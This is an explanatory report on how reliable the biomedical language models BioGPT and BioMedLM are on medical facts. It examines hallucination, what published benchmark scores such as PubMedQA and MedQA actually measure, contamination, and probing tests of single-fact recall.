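# How reliable BioGPT, BioMedLM and similar biomedical language models are on medical facts

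## What BioGPT and BioMedLM are and how they produce medical statements

BioGPT and BioMedLM are language models trained only on biomedical literature. They write text one fragment at a time. Microsoft Research published BioGPT in 2022. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and the company MosaicML released BioMedLM that December as PubMedGPT. They later renamed it because the US National Institutes of Health hold the trademark on "PubMed", according to Stanford CRFM's *Model Card for BioMedLM 2.7B*. PubMed is an index of biomedical papers, and both models' training text comes from it. Both models can write fluent, professional sentences about a disease, a gene or a drug, but nothing in how they generate text guarantees that those sentences are true.

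BioGPT and BioMedLM are old, small models, but people still download and study them. The download page for Microsoft's *BioGPT-Large*, the larger of two BioGPT versions, listed 2,331 downloads in one month of mid-2026. Researchers also use both models to study biomedical language models in general, meaning text-generating models trained wholly or mainly on biomedical text. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) used BioGPT-Large and BioMedLM as their two specialised models, alongside four general ones.

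### How a model arrives at a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes for every entry in its vocabulary the probability that this entry comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (also known as weights), the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until those probabilities fit a large body of text. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *BioGPT*, write the objective as

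$$\min\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log P(s_j \mid s_{j-1}, s_{j-2},\dots,s_1)$$

where *D* is the collection of texts, *n<sub>i</sub>* the number of tokens in text *i*, and *s<sub>j</sub>* the token at position *j*. Each token adds a cost, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave 50% to the token that the author really wrote, the cost is 0.69; if it gave 1%, the cost is 4.6. Training pushes the average down, and BioMedLM's makers minimised the same kind of cost.

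Training counts a token as correct if it matches the source text, whether or not the statement is true, so an abstract that reports a mistaken finding counts as much as a sound one. The model learns to favour true statements only to the extent that authors keep writing them.

Given the opening "Bicalutamide is", a model might assign "an" a probability of 40%, "a" 30% and "used" 5% (made-up figures). The program picks one, say "an", adds it to the text and runs the model again on "Bicalutamide is an". Now "androgen" is likely, because abstracts about this drug often continue that way, and after it "receptor" and "antagonist". This statement is correct, since bicalutamide is a prostate cancer drug that blocks the androgen receptor, but the program looked nothing up, and it produces each later clause the same way. When Luo and colleagues gave BioGPT the drug's name, it produced this correct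 opening and then a statement that the drug is approved for advanced prostate cancer in patients for whom docetaxel chemotherapy had failed or was unsuitable. It then attached nearly the same docetaxel condition to two further stages of the disease, one of them early-stage cancer. BioGPT did not check these claims against a drug label, which would show whether they are right.

A setting determines how the program picks each token. In beam search, which Luo and colleagues used for free text, it keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. In sampling, it draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so one opening can lead to many texts. Microsoft's *Model Card for BioGPT* shows five sampled continuations of "COVID-19 is". One lists routes of transmission, and another calls it a common condition that affects about 1.1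 million people in the United States. Beam search can also produce false statements. From the same opening, it produced a sentence that put both cases and deaths at more than 800,000 as of 11 March 2020, as if nearly every patient had died.

An early error can also lead to later ones. During training, the model always predicts from the preceding words in the human-written text, but in use it predicts from what it has just written. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls this mismatch exposure bias and describes how one wrong token early on becomes context for everything after it. If the first clause puts a drug in the wrong class, the most likely continuation is a mechanism and a disease that fit that class.

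### Hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that no source supports. This definition combines two in current use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and mentions a common alternative, output that is not grounded in the training text or the prompt. A statement can be unsupported without being false. For example, a model that summarises a trial report may add a side effect that the drug really has but the report never mentions. This is still a hallucination, because a reader who trusts the summary would believe something false about the trial.

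One might blame such errors on mistakes in the literature, or on the habit of writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues argue that neither is needed. They assume a training text without a single error and prove that a base model, which is what the first round of training produces, will generally err all the same if it fits that text well. The proof turns writing into judging. Any language model can double as a judge of statements: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as an error otherwise. Now test the judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random plausible errors. Roughly,

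$$\text{rate of errors in writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{rate of misjudged statements}$$

The exact bound subtracts two terms. Both are small when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements and the model's probabilities match the training text well overall. A model that cannot distinguish the true statement from plausible false ones must therefore write some of the false ones.

The bound matters most for arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Medical facts follow more patterns than birthdays do, since a drug's name often indicates its class. But the gene that causes a particular rare syndrome is probably closer to a birthday. A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" to every question,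 but it would then no longer be imitating its training text.

### The two models

Both models copy the design of GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI, and differ mainly in size and in training text.

| | BioGPT | BioMedLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 347 million | 2.7 billion |
| Layers | 24 | 32 |
| Vocabulary | 42,384 tokens | 28,896 tokens |
| Training text | 15 million PubMed titles and abstracts | PubMed abstracts and full articles, 34.6 billion tokens |
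| Tokens processed in training | about 105 billion | 300 billion |
| End of the text | before 2021 | summer 2020 |

Luo and colleagues also built BioGPT-Large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model based on the largest GPT-2 design. For the original BioGPT, they collected every PubMed item last updated before 2021 and removed those without an abstract.

BioMedLM's training text comes from the Pile, a public collection that the research group EleutherAI put together for training language models. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists 90 GiB of full articles from PubMed Central, an open archive, and 19 GiB of abstracts from 30 million publications. More than four fifths of the training text by volume is therefore full articles, which include the methods, doses and secondary results that abstracts leave out. However, the full articles cover fewer publications and lean towards recent ones.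 *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) records that EleutherAI gathered all of this text between June and September 2020, so even the newest of it was more than two years old when BioMedLM was released.

Because PubMed is small compared with the general text collections usually used to train models of this size, BioMedLM's training run went through it 8.67 times. Stanford CRFM (2022) said it had doubted that so much repetition would help, but the model's fit kept improving until the end of training.

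The makers of earlier biomedical models such as BioBERT took a general model and continued its training on PubMed. Microsoft's *Domain-specific language model pretraining for biomedical natural language processing*, a post about PubMedBERT, argues that training on general text need not help, because biomedical text differs so much from news and web pages. PubMedBERT learned only from biomedical text and outperformed its predecessors. It is built to analyse text and does little writing, but Luo and colleagues used the same approach to train BioGPT, which generates text.

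Training a model from scratch also lets its makers choose the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, splits "thrombin" (an enzyme in blood clotting) into "th", "rom" and "bin", while BioMedLM's keeps it whole. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024) argue in *BioMedLM* that splitting the word scatters what the model learns about thrombin over pieces that unrelated words share. They tested this on two models of 125 million parameters that differed only in the tokeniser. On MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the biomedical tokeniser raised the score slightly, from 33.05% to 34.98%. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* that a model with a PubMed vocabulary produced more correct facts than BioBERT, which has a general one. They thought the vocabulary might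 be the reason, though the two models also differed in other ways.

Bolton and colleagues argue for small, open models because they object to the fees of large commercial models, to sending patient data over the internet, to secret training data, and to a hospital's dependence on a company that may withdraw its model at any time. BioMedLM runs on a laptop, and anyone may download it and see what it was trained on. They made this argument in March 2024, fifteen months after BioMedLM's release. The original announcement focused more on how the make-up of the training text affects a model. To explain BioGPT's size, Luo and colleagues wrote that they could not follow the design of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, because it was too large.

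The open training text is the most useful of these properties for judging reliability. When BioMedLM gets a fact wrong, a researcher can check whether the fact appears in PubMed, and how often. Yi and colleagues did much the same for thousands of medical facts, counting the PubMed documents that mention both halves of each fact.

### Base models and fine-tuned versions

"BioMedLM" can mean several programs. The base model learned to reproduce PubMed text, and Bolton and colleagues describe it as "not well suited for question response". Journal articles rarely pose a question and answer it in the next line, so a question is an unusual prompt for a model trained to continue them.

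Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on examples of one task, changes this. Bolton and colleagues fine-tuned one version for multiple-choice exams. It joins the question to each option in turn, runs the model on each combination, and passes the result to a small added classifier, which scores the option. It then picks the option with the highest score. This version writes no text, so it cannot hallucinate in the sense above, but it can choose the wrong option.

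Another version answers patients' questions in paragraphs. To build it, Bolton and colleagues collected more than 53,000 questions with answers from public web pages, so its facts no longer come from PubMed alone. Some of these pages were Wikipedia articles, whose sections the researchers turned into questions and answers. For example, the section on signs and symptoms in the article on plantar fasciitis, a painful heel condition, became the answer to "What are the signs and symptoms of plantar fasciitis?" The model's output reads like a patient leaflet, but the researchers acknowledge that it still hallucinates, especially numbers.

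Luo and colleagues likewise fine-tuned BioGPT separately for each task, so a high score for one version is weak evidence of how well another performs. They inserted artificial tokens, usually nine, between the source text and the answer, and training adjusted the tokens' values to steer the model towards the task. In its model card, Stanford CRFM recommends fine-tuning BioMedLM for question answering but advises against using it to generate text in production, with or without fine-tuning.

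### Recall and extraction

Testing facts one by one requires writing them in a standard form. A knowledge triple states a fact as subject, relation and object, such as (Diabetes, treated_by, Insulin). Medical databases hold millions of these triples, and a template turns each into a test item. Yi and colleagues turn the diabetes triple into the question "What is Diabetes treated by?" and check whether the reply contains "Insulin". Sung and colleagues use fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one that names hepatitis and leaves a blank for its symptoms.

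In both cases the model receives no source text and has to produce the answer from its weights, which this report calls recall. (Papers also use the word for a test metric, the share of true items that a system finds.) In extraction, the model receives a document and has to find the fact in it. For drug–target extraction, Luo and colleagues train BioGPT to read a document and write out the triples in a fixed form, such as "the relation between dextropropoxyphene and mu-type opioid receptor is inhibitor". This painkiller actually activates the receptor, but an extraction counts as correct if it matches what annotators marked in the document, even when that is pharmacologically wrong.

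A model may be good at extracting facts from a document but bad at recalling them without it, because a fact in the document may not be stored in the model's weights. This distinction matters for all the evidence on BioGPT and BioMedLM. BioGPT's best-known result is on PubMedQA, a test that supplies the text of a PubMed abstract with each question, whereas a doctor who types a drug's name and reads the model's continuation relies on recall.

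Someone deciding whether to trust such a model can start with the published scores and the ability each one measures, then look at tests of recall on single facts and checks of longer text, where one answer can hold many claims. Harder tests cover rare diseases, facts that few papers mention, and relations between drugs. A model that fails these might still be usable if it indicated when an answer was unreliable, which needs a separate test. Some errors will trace back to the training text, which contains outdated and retracted work. Understanding the faults and their causes helps in judging the remedies, comparing a specialised model with a general one, and deciding about use with patients.

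## What the published test scores measure

BioGPT's best-known score is its accuracy on PubMedQA, which Luo and colleagues report as 78.2% for the original model and 81.0% for BioGPT-Large. PubMedQA is the only question-answering test in their paper. In the other tests, BioGPT extracted drug relations from documents, sorted abstracts by topic or continued a text. BioMedLM's published scores on five question-answering tests range from 50% to 96%. None of these scores measures what share of either model's statements would be correct if a user asked it for medical facts.

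### PubMedQA as a reading test

About 760,000 articles in PubMed have a question as their title. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) turned some of them into a test called *PubMedQA*. They took articles with sectioned abstracts, removed the conclusion from each abstract and kept the rest as source text. Two medical students answered 1,000 of the title questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe", and 500 of these form the test set.

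One title asks whether statins taken before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The supplied abstract reports that the rate was significantly lower with statins (16%) than without (33%). Someone who had never heard of statins could answer "yes". Jin and colleagues examined 200 items and found that 75.5% of the abstracts explained their numbers in words like this. Another 21% gave only the numbers, which are harder to interpret but still require little outside knowledge.

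The label also records what one paper found, which may differ from what is true. Jin and colleagues chose "yes" whenever a paper's results supported that answer. If a larger trial later refuted the statin finding, "yes" would still be the correct answer in PubMedQA.

Models rank differently on PubMedQA than on medical exams, which is evidence that PubMedQA doesn't measure medical knowledge. Its online leaderboard lists 75.2% for GPT-4, OpenAI's large general model of 2023, almost six points below BioGPT-Large. On MedQA, which uses US licensing-exam questions, GPT-4 scored 81.4%, while BioGPT-Large scored 40.7% in *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA* (Bolton, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). Part of the PubMedQA gap arises because Luo and colleagues fine-tuned BioGPT for this test, while GPT-4 had no such training. But small general models also score much higher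 on PubMedQA than on exam questions. *M-QALM* (2024) reports 70.0% on PubMedQA and 36.1% on US licensing questions for Flan-T5, a general model with 3 billion parameters.

A program that always answers "yes" would score 55.2%, because that is the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". This is a more sensible minimum for comparison than the 33.3% expected from choosing randomly among the three labels. PubMedBERT, Microsoft's earlier biomedical model, scored 55.8%.

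### The claim of human parity

On 26 January 2023, Microsoft announced that BioGPT had reached "human parity" in answering questions from biomedical research, as Clinical Trials Arena reported. The Decoder's *BioGPT is a Microsoft language model trained for biomedical tasks* repeated the claim, describing the performance as "at the level of human experts". The claim is based on BioGPT-Large's score of 81.0%, compared with a human score of 78.0%.

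The human score is a by-product of how Jin and colleagues labelled the questions. One annotator read the whole abstract, including the conclusion. The other read only the text a model would be given. Where their labels differed, the two discussed the item until they agreed, or dropped it. Jin and colleagues then scored each annotator against the agreed labels. The one without the conclusion got 78.0% and the one with it got 90.4%. Jin and colleagues call these figures lower bounds on human performance, because several annotators working together usually do better and the team had the resources to test only one at a time. A claim of "human parity" therefore compares a model with one person who has a medical education but no particular expertise in the topics of the 500 papers.

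Chance also matters with 500 questions. If a test-taker has a true accuracy *p* and answers *n* questions, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times 0.22}{500}} \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 percentage points either way. At 81% the margin is 3.4 points. BioGPT-Large's lead over the annotator is 3 points, or 15 questions.

Because the annotator and BioGPT-Large answered the same questions, a sharper comparison would use only those that one got right and the other got wrong. The annotator made 110 errors and BioGPT-Large made 95. For that lead to be statistically significant, both would have to have missed at least 74 of the same questions, but Luo and colleagues give only the total score, which doesn't show how many errors were shared. The result can fairly be described as showing that BioGPT-Large is on par with this annotator, but not that it is better.

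A model can also score well on accuracy without being able to recognise mixed results, which matter in medicine. Only 11% of the answers are "maybe", which the annotators used mostly where a paper's answer held under some conditions and failed under others, so a model that never answered "maybe" could still score 89%. Jin and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels with equal weight. The F1 score for "maybe", for example, is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's "maybe" answers that are correct and the share of the true "maybe" items that it labels "maybe". The annotator's macro-F1 was 72.2%. A Microsoft system built on GPT-3.5 beat the annotator on accuracy, with 79.6%, but its macro-F1 was only 55.8%. Luo and colleagues published only accuracy for BioGPT, so their result doesn't show whether it can recognise mixed results.

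It is also unresolved whether BioGPT was given the answer text, meaning the conclusion of the abstract, when it was tested on PubMedQA. Stanford CRFM wrote in its launch post for BioMedLM that BioGPT's 78.2% came from the version of the test that includes this text. Luo and colleagues write that they used the harder version without it. If Stanford CRFM was right, BioGPT's score should be compared with the human score of 90.4%, which is 12 points higher. The Stanford team's later paper lists BioGPT-Large's 81.0% directly above other models' scores without repeating the objection, which suggests that the team may have dropped it. The PubMedQA leaderboard, with entries up to April 2024, doesn't list BioGPT.

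### BioMedLM's five tests

Bolton and colleagues tested BioMedLM on questions that come with a source text (PubMedQA and BioASQ) and on exam questions with four options and no source text (MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU). MedMCQA comes from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India, and MMLU is a broad collection of exams that includes several medical and biological subjects. The last column of the table gives scores for GPT-Neo 2.7B, a general model the same size as BioMedLM.

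| Test | Supplied with the question | Test questions | BioMedLM | GPT-Neo 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | four options | 1,273 | 50.3% | 37.7% |
| MedQA, with extra training questions | four options | 1,273 | 54.7% | not reported |
| MedMCQA | four options | 4,183 | 57.3% | not reported |
| MMLU, medical genetics | four options | 100 | 69.0% | not reported |
| PubMedQA | abstract without conclusion | 500 | 74.4% | 66.1% |
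| BioASQ | passages from abstracts | 140 | 95.7% | 67.1% |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different scores of 54.1% for MedQA with extra training, 57.4% for MedMCQA and 70.0% for medical genetics. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion, and the one in genetics amounts to a single question. It matters more that genetics was BioMedLM's best MMLU subject. The model scored between 59.6% and 63.1% in clinical knowledge, professional medicine and college biology.

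The highest score in the table, 95.7% on BioASQ, is the weakest evidence of recall because the test supplies passages to answer from. One sample question is whether BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain, increases after intensive exercise in athletes. The passages include a sentence saying that running a marathon significantly increases a closely related blood marker in healthy adults. The model has to match the question to that sentence and choose "yes" or "no". The test has 140 questions, so a score of 95.7% is 134 correct answers. DRAGON, which has about an eighth of BioMedLM's parameters, got 135.

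The exams come closer to testing recall, because the knowledge has to be in the model's weights. In a sample MedQA question, a 45-year-old woman has fever and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, and the model has to choose whether to order an ultrasound, CT scan, MRI scan or X-ray first. The model only has to rank the ultrasound above three alternatives, while a doctor in an emergency department has to think of it.

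The added classifier described earlier scored the options supplied with each exam question, so BioMedLM did not write its answers either. Bolton and colleagues found that using the classifier raised accuracy by several points over having the model generate an answer. In the comparison by Bolton, Xiong and colleagues, the models had to write the letter of the correct option, and BioMedLM scored 46.3% on MedQA, four points lower than with the classifier. The two studies also differed in their fine-tuning, so the classifier may not account for the whole gap. In both studies, the model chose from options that included the correct answer.

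### Correcting for guessing

A model that picks among four options at random gets 25% right, so a score of 50.3% overstates what it knows. The standard correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its expected score *s* is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{4s-1}{3}$$

BioMedLM scored 50.3% on MedQA, which has four options per question. If the model picks at random on every question it can't answer, it answers (4 × 0.503 − 1)/3, or about 34%, of the questions without guessing. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 337 without guessing and get about 166 of the other 663 right by chance, so about a third of its 503 correct answers would be luck.

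The same formula gives 40% for the version with extra training questions, 43% for MedMCQA and 59% for medical genetics. It gives 28% for the BioMedLM version that wrote the answer letter and 21% for BioGPT-Large under the same conditions.

But the assumption is crude, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low. A model that never knows the answer but can always rule out two of the four options would score 50%, which the formula would convert to knowing a third of the answers. Such partial knowledge is likely, because an emergency patient's symptoms often make some options implausible. A fine-tuned model may also have learned patterns in how exams are written, such as correct options being longer or more carefully worded. Both effects make 34% too high as an estimate of full knowledge.

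False associations have the opposite effect. If the training text has led a model to associate a disease with the wrong drug, and that drug is among the options, the model will pick it every time and do worse than chance on such questions. The formula then understates how many other questions the model can answer without guessing. It also can't distinguish these errors from wrong guesses, although a confident wrong answer is worse for a user than no answer. The 34% is best read as a reminder that half marks on a four-option exam indicate much less than half the knowledge, not as a forecast of how often BioMedLM would answer correctly without the options.

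### The comparison with GPT-Neo

Bolton and colleagues based their case for specialised training on a comparison between BioMedLM and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has almost the same number of parameters and a similar design. EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo on the whole of the Pile, which includes web pages, computer code and legal text. Bolton and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo on three of the tests, and BioMedLM beat it by 12.6 points on MedQA, 8.3 on PubMedQA and 28.6 on BioASQ. After the correction for guessing, GPT-Neo's MedQA score is 17%, half of BioMedLM's.

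This is good evidence that the training recipe worked at this size, but it doesn't show which part of the recipe was responsible. GPT-Neo's training text, the Pile, also contained the PubMed papers, which made up about an eighth of it. Models of GPT-Neo's size usually train on 300 to 400 billion tokens, so GPT-Neo probably trained on the PubMed text once or twice. BioMedLM trained on it almost nine times and also had a biomedical vocabulary. Repetition may therefore explain as much of the gap as the absence of other text.

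The MedQA gap between BioMedLM and GPT-Neo also depends on how well GPT-Neo was fine-tuned. When Stanford CRFM launched BioMedLM in December 2022, it reported a MedQA score of 33.3% for GPT-Neo and 50.3% for BioMedLM. In the March 2024 paper, GPT-Neo scored 37.7% and BioMedLM's score was unchanged. This cut BioMedLM's lead from 17.0 points to 12.6, presumably because the team found better settings for GPT-Neo.

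On BioASQ, GPT-Neo got 94 of 140 questions right. A plausible explanation for its errors is that 670 training examples were too few to teach a general model of this size to judge biomedical passages, though enough for a model trained almost entirely on biomedical text. Missing medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the passages contained the evidence. Bolton and colleagues also found that BioMedLM's scores on PubMedQA and BioASQ rose significantly when they put the question after the passage instead of before it, so a user who lays out the prompt differently may not get the published accuracy.

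### Test questions in the training text

Researchers call it contamination when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training text. The model may then answer from memory of the test, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

PubMedQA's test answers are likely to appear in the models' training text. Its questions are titles of PubMed articles, and the conclusions it withholds are the last part of their abstracts. BioGPT's training text runs to the end of 2020, more than a year after PubMedQA appeared. Unless Luo and colleagues removed the 500 test articles, most of them were probably in that text, with the question as the title and the answer about 240 words below. BioMedLM's training text has the same problem. BioASQ also draws on PubMed abstracts.

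How much training on PubMed abstracts raised the PubMedQA scores is uncertain. Such training alone clearly isn't enough for a high score, because PubMedBERT had it too and did hardly better than answering "yes" every time. GPT-Neo, which also had PubMed in its training text, reached 66.1%. BioGPT probably did better because it trained on more questions. Besides the 450 labelled training questions, Luo and colleagues used two further sets that Jin and colleagues had released: 61,200 unlabelled questions, and 211,300 that a program had made by turning titles such as "X predicts Y" into questions. An earlier model, BioBERT, scored 57.0% when trained on the labelled questions alone and 67.7% when trained on all three sets. Bolton and colleagues attribute BioMedLM's lower PubMedQA score to the small number of training questions, and suggest trying BioGPT's approach. A cleaner test of both models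 would use articles published from 2021 onwards, which neither had in its training text.

The exam scores are less suspect because the questions come from websites and books, while BioMedLM was trained on journal articles. Anyone can search its training text for a given question, whereas Bolton and colleagues note that it is difficult to assess whether test questions leaked into the training data of closed models like GPT-4. A smaller concern is overlap between the test and the questions used for fine-tuning. Adding 182,822 MedMCQA questions raised BioMedLM's MedQA score from 50.3% to 54.7%, and some of those questions are bound to cover the same material as the test. Students also prepare for exams this way, but it makes the score a weaker guide to how the model handles questions that would not appear on an exam.

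### Exam scores and open-ended answers

Someone who asks a model about a treatment wants a written answer, so the value of an exam score depends on whether it predicts the quality of such answers. In a small test of this, Bolton, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on MedQA and, separately, on 61,400 health questions with answers from web pages. Three physicians then rated the models' paragraph-length answers to patients' questions without knowing which model had written which. Each physician reviewed 45 questions with four answers apiece. On the scale for medical errors, an answer started at 5 points and lost one for each error, down to a minimum of 1.

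| Model | Parameters | MedQA | Freedom from errors (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioGPT-Large | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 3.97 |
| BioMedLM | 2.7 billion | 46.3% | 4.10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7 billion | 47.3% | 4.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 59.1% | 4.45 |

The two rankings agree, but with only four models this is weak support for using exam scores to choose between models. The sizes of the gaps between models also don't match. On the exam, BioMedLM beat BioGPT-Large by almost six points, while LLaMA 2, a general model from Meta, beat BioMedLM by only one. In the physicians' error ratings, LLaMA 2's lead over BioMedLM was larger than BioMedLM's lead over BioGPT-Large, though neither was statistically significant.

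The exam score is a poor predictor of how many errors an answer will contain. BioMedLM's rating of 4.10 corresponds to roughly one medical error per answer, which can't be worked out from its exam score of 46.3%. A paragraph contains many claims, most of them easier than an exam question, so a model that gets more than half of MedQA's questions wrong can still write mostly correct paragraphs. It can also add a wrong dose to an otherwise correct answer, which it can't do on a multiple-choice exam.

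## Testing recall one fact at a time

A licensing-exam question draws on many facts, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one the model lacked. In probing, an assessor tests one fact at a time by turning a knowledge triple into a question or an unfinished sentence and checking the model's answer. The main biomedical probing tests date from 2021, before BioGPT and BioMedLM came out, so they don't cover either model. They are still useful because they show how to run such a test and how easily its score can mislead.

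### From a triple to a score

Sung and colleagues built BioLAMA, a test with about 49,000 items on 36 relations. They took 22,000 items from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), which records how chemicals affect genes and diseases. Another 21,200 came from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large collection of medical vocabularies, and 5,900 from the public database Wikidata. They discarded items whose subject contains the answer, such as "iron deficiency" with the answer "iron", because a model could get these right by copying.

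For each relation, the researchers and domain experts wrote a template. The one for drug treatments is "The standard treatment for patients with [X] is a drug such as [Y]." A program puts a disease in place of X, collects the model's most probable answers for Y and compares them with a list of accepted names. The score is

$$\text{Acc@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,P_i^{(k)}\cap A_i\neq\varnothing\,\big]$$

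where *N* is the number of items, *P<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup>* the model's top *k* answers to item *i*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* the accepted answers. The bracket counts as 1 if at least one of the *k* answers is on the list and as 0 otherwise.

The table shows this for Bio-LM, a biomedical model with a PubMed vocabulary, on three diseases. The table's lists of accepted drugs are simplified and may differ from BioLAMA's.

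| Disease | Bio-LM's five answers, most probable first | Accepted | First answer correct | One of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | zanamivir; interferon; peramivir; oseltamivir or peramivir; doxycycline | zanamivir, oseltamivir, peramivir | yes | yes |
| Haverhill fever | doxycycline; ciprofloxacin; penicillin; erythromycin; azithromycin | penicillin | no | yes |
| Cryptosporidiosis | amphotericin B; praziquantel; itraconazole; albendazole; fluconazole | nitazoxanide | no | no |

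Acc@1 is therefore 1/3 and Acc@5 is 2/3. The last row is a typical near miss, in which Bio-LM listed three antifungal drugs and two drugs against worms for cryptosporidiosis, a gut infection with a single-celled parasite.

On all 561 test diseases, Bio-LM scored 20.1% for the first answer and 39.6% for the top five with OptiPrompt, a method that replaces the template's words with numerical values trained on example facts. It did about as well with the hand-written sentence, scoring 22.5% and 39.8%. BioBERT scored 1.1% and 4.1% with the same sentence. BEST, a keyword search tool for PubMed, scored 22.8% and 47.2%, so for treatments the best model was no better than a search engine.

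Treatments were among Bio-LM's better relations. The averages over the three sources are much lower:

| Method | Acc@1 | Acc@5 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (general model), hand-written templates | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| BioBERT, hand-written templates | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Bio-LM, hand-written templates | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| Bio-LM, OptiPrompt | 7.3% | 18.5% |
| BEST keyword search | 5.2% | 11.6% |
| Always the relation's most common answer | 8.9% | not reported |

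Biomedical training clearly helped. But a program that gave the same answer to every item in a relation would have beaten every model on first-answer accuracy, even though Sung and colleagues had already reduced how often the most common answers appeared.

### Answers that the sentence itself favours

The models often behaved much like that program. One BioLAMA template is a prompt for diseases that increase after exposure to a chemical. For two unrelated antibiotics and a breakdown product of a stress hormone, Bio-LM gave the same five diseases in varying order: hypertension, hepatitis, cancer, asthma and diabetes. Its highest Acc@1 on any relation was 27.7%, for symptoms in UMLS. In all four examples Sung and colleagues print for this relation, its first answer was "headache" or "pain".

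To measure the effect, they ran each template with the subject removed, as in "The treatment for ___ is ___", so that the model's answer could depend only on the wording. For each relation, they then compared how often each answer ranked first when the subject was present with how probable it was when the subject was missing. For example, "pain" might rank first for 20% of diseases and have a probability of 30% when no disease is named. The prompt bias is the correlation between these two distributions, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. It was above 0.6 for the language models and lower for the keyword search.

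Some of this bias is reasonable. Pain is a common symptom, and a doctor who had to guess without knowing the disease might say "pain" too. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the model knows nothing about the subject. A more direct check is to score the answers given without a subject against the same lists of accepted answers. If, hypothetically, 25% of those answers were correct and 28% were correct with the full sentences, naming the disease would have added only three percentage points.

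Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran the control in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, using general facts such as birthplaces. BERT's first answer was correct for 30.4% of the items in LAMA, the test on which BioLAMA is modelled. On a comparable test they built, in which the correct answers for each relation were equally common, the score fell to 16.5%. The five most common correct answers covered 8% of the new items on average, but BERT's five most frequent answers made up 52% of its output. About half of its score on LAMA had depended on the correct answers happening to be ones it gave often.

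### Symptoms, treatments, tests and procedures

*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Disease Knowledge* (Alghanmi, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2021) examines whether models capture some aspects of a disease better than others. In its test, DisKnE, a model must classify whether a sentence about a patient indicates a given disease. In one example, the patient has started taking the cough and cold medicines Mucinex and Robitussin, and the correct disease is sinus disease. For each correct sentence and disease pairing, the test includes incorrect pairings that replace the disease with up to ten similar diseases.

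This tests recall less purely than BioLAMA does, because the models needed fine-tuning to make the decision. However, Alghanmi and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that mentioned the disease being tested, so knowledge about that disease had to come from the model's original training.

They compared BERT with three models trained on scientific or clinical text: BioBERT, SciBERT and ClinicalBERT. On symptoms, the four models were effectively tied. BERT had an F1 score of 51 out of 100 and the others scored 47 to 49, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. On treatments, BioBERT led with 54 and BERT came last with 45. On procedures such as surgery, SciBERT averaged about 62 over ten diseases, compared with 46 for BERT and 44 for BioBERT. SciBERT also led on laboratory tests and scans, where all four models did poorly.

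Alghanmi and colleagues suggest that BERT's training text explains the pattern. It included Wikipedia, which describes symptoms at length, while research articles may contain more about treatments and procedures. This is plausible, but the test had only 60 correct pairings for treatments and 112 for symptoms, and scores for single diseases ranged from 0 to 100.

The choice of wrong answers also affected the ranking. When the researchers used randomly chosen diseases as the wrong answers, BERT fell behind the biomedical models in every medical category except procedures. Biomedical training seems to have helped more with distinguishing unrelated diseases than similar ones, which are harder to tell apart in diagnosis.

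DisKnE has a control similar to the missing-subject one, in which the model reads only the diagnosis. In an early form of the test, a full sentence stated the diagnosis. ClinicalBERT scored 64 on treatments when it read both sentences and 65 when it read only the diagnosis, so the information about the patient's treatment had not helped. Alghanmi and colleagues then shortened the diagnosis to just the disease name. ClinicalBERT scored 60 with the patient's sentence and 29 without it, which is much better evidence that it was using medical knowledge.

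### How the method changes the score

A low score can also result from the way a model is tested. In *Rewire-then-Probe*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2021) used UMLS to build MedLAMA, which has 1,000 queries for each of 19 relations, including which diseases a drug may treat. With existing probing methods, no model got more than 1% of first answers right. BioBERT had the best Acc@10, with a correct answer among its top ten for 3.0% of queries. SciFive, a biomedical model that generates its answers as text, reached 2.0% on the same measure. One difficulty is that 97% of the answers are longer than one token, while fill-in-the-blank models learn mainly to restore single tokens.

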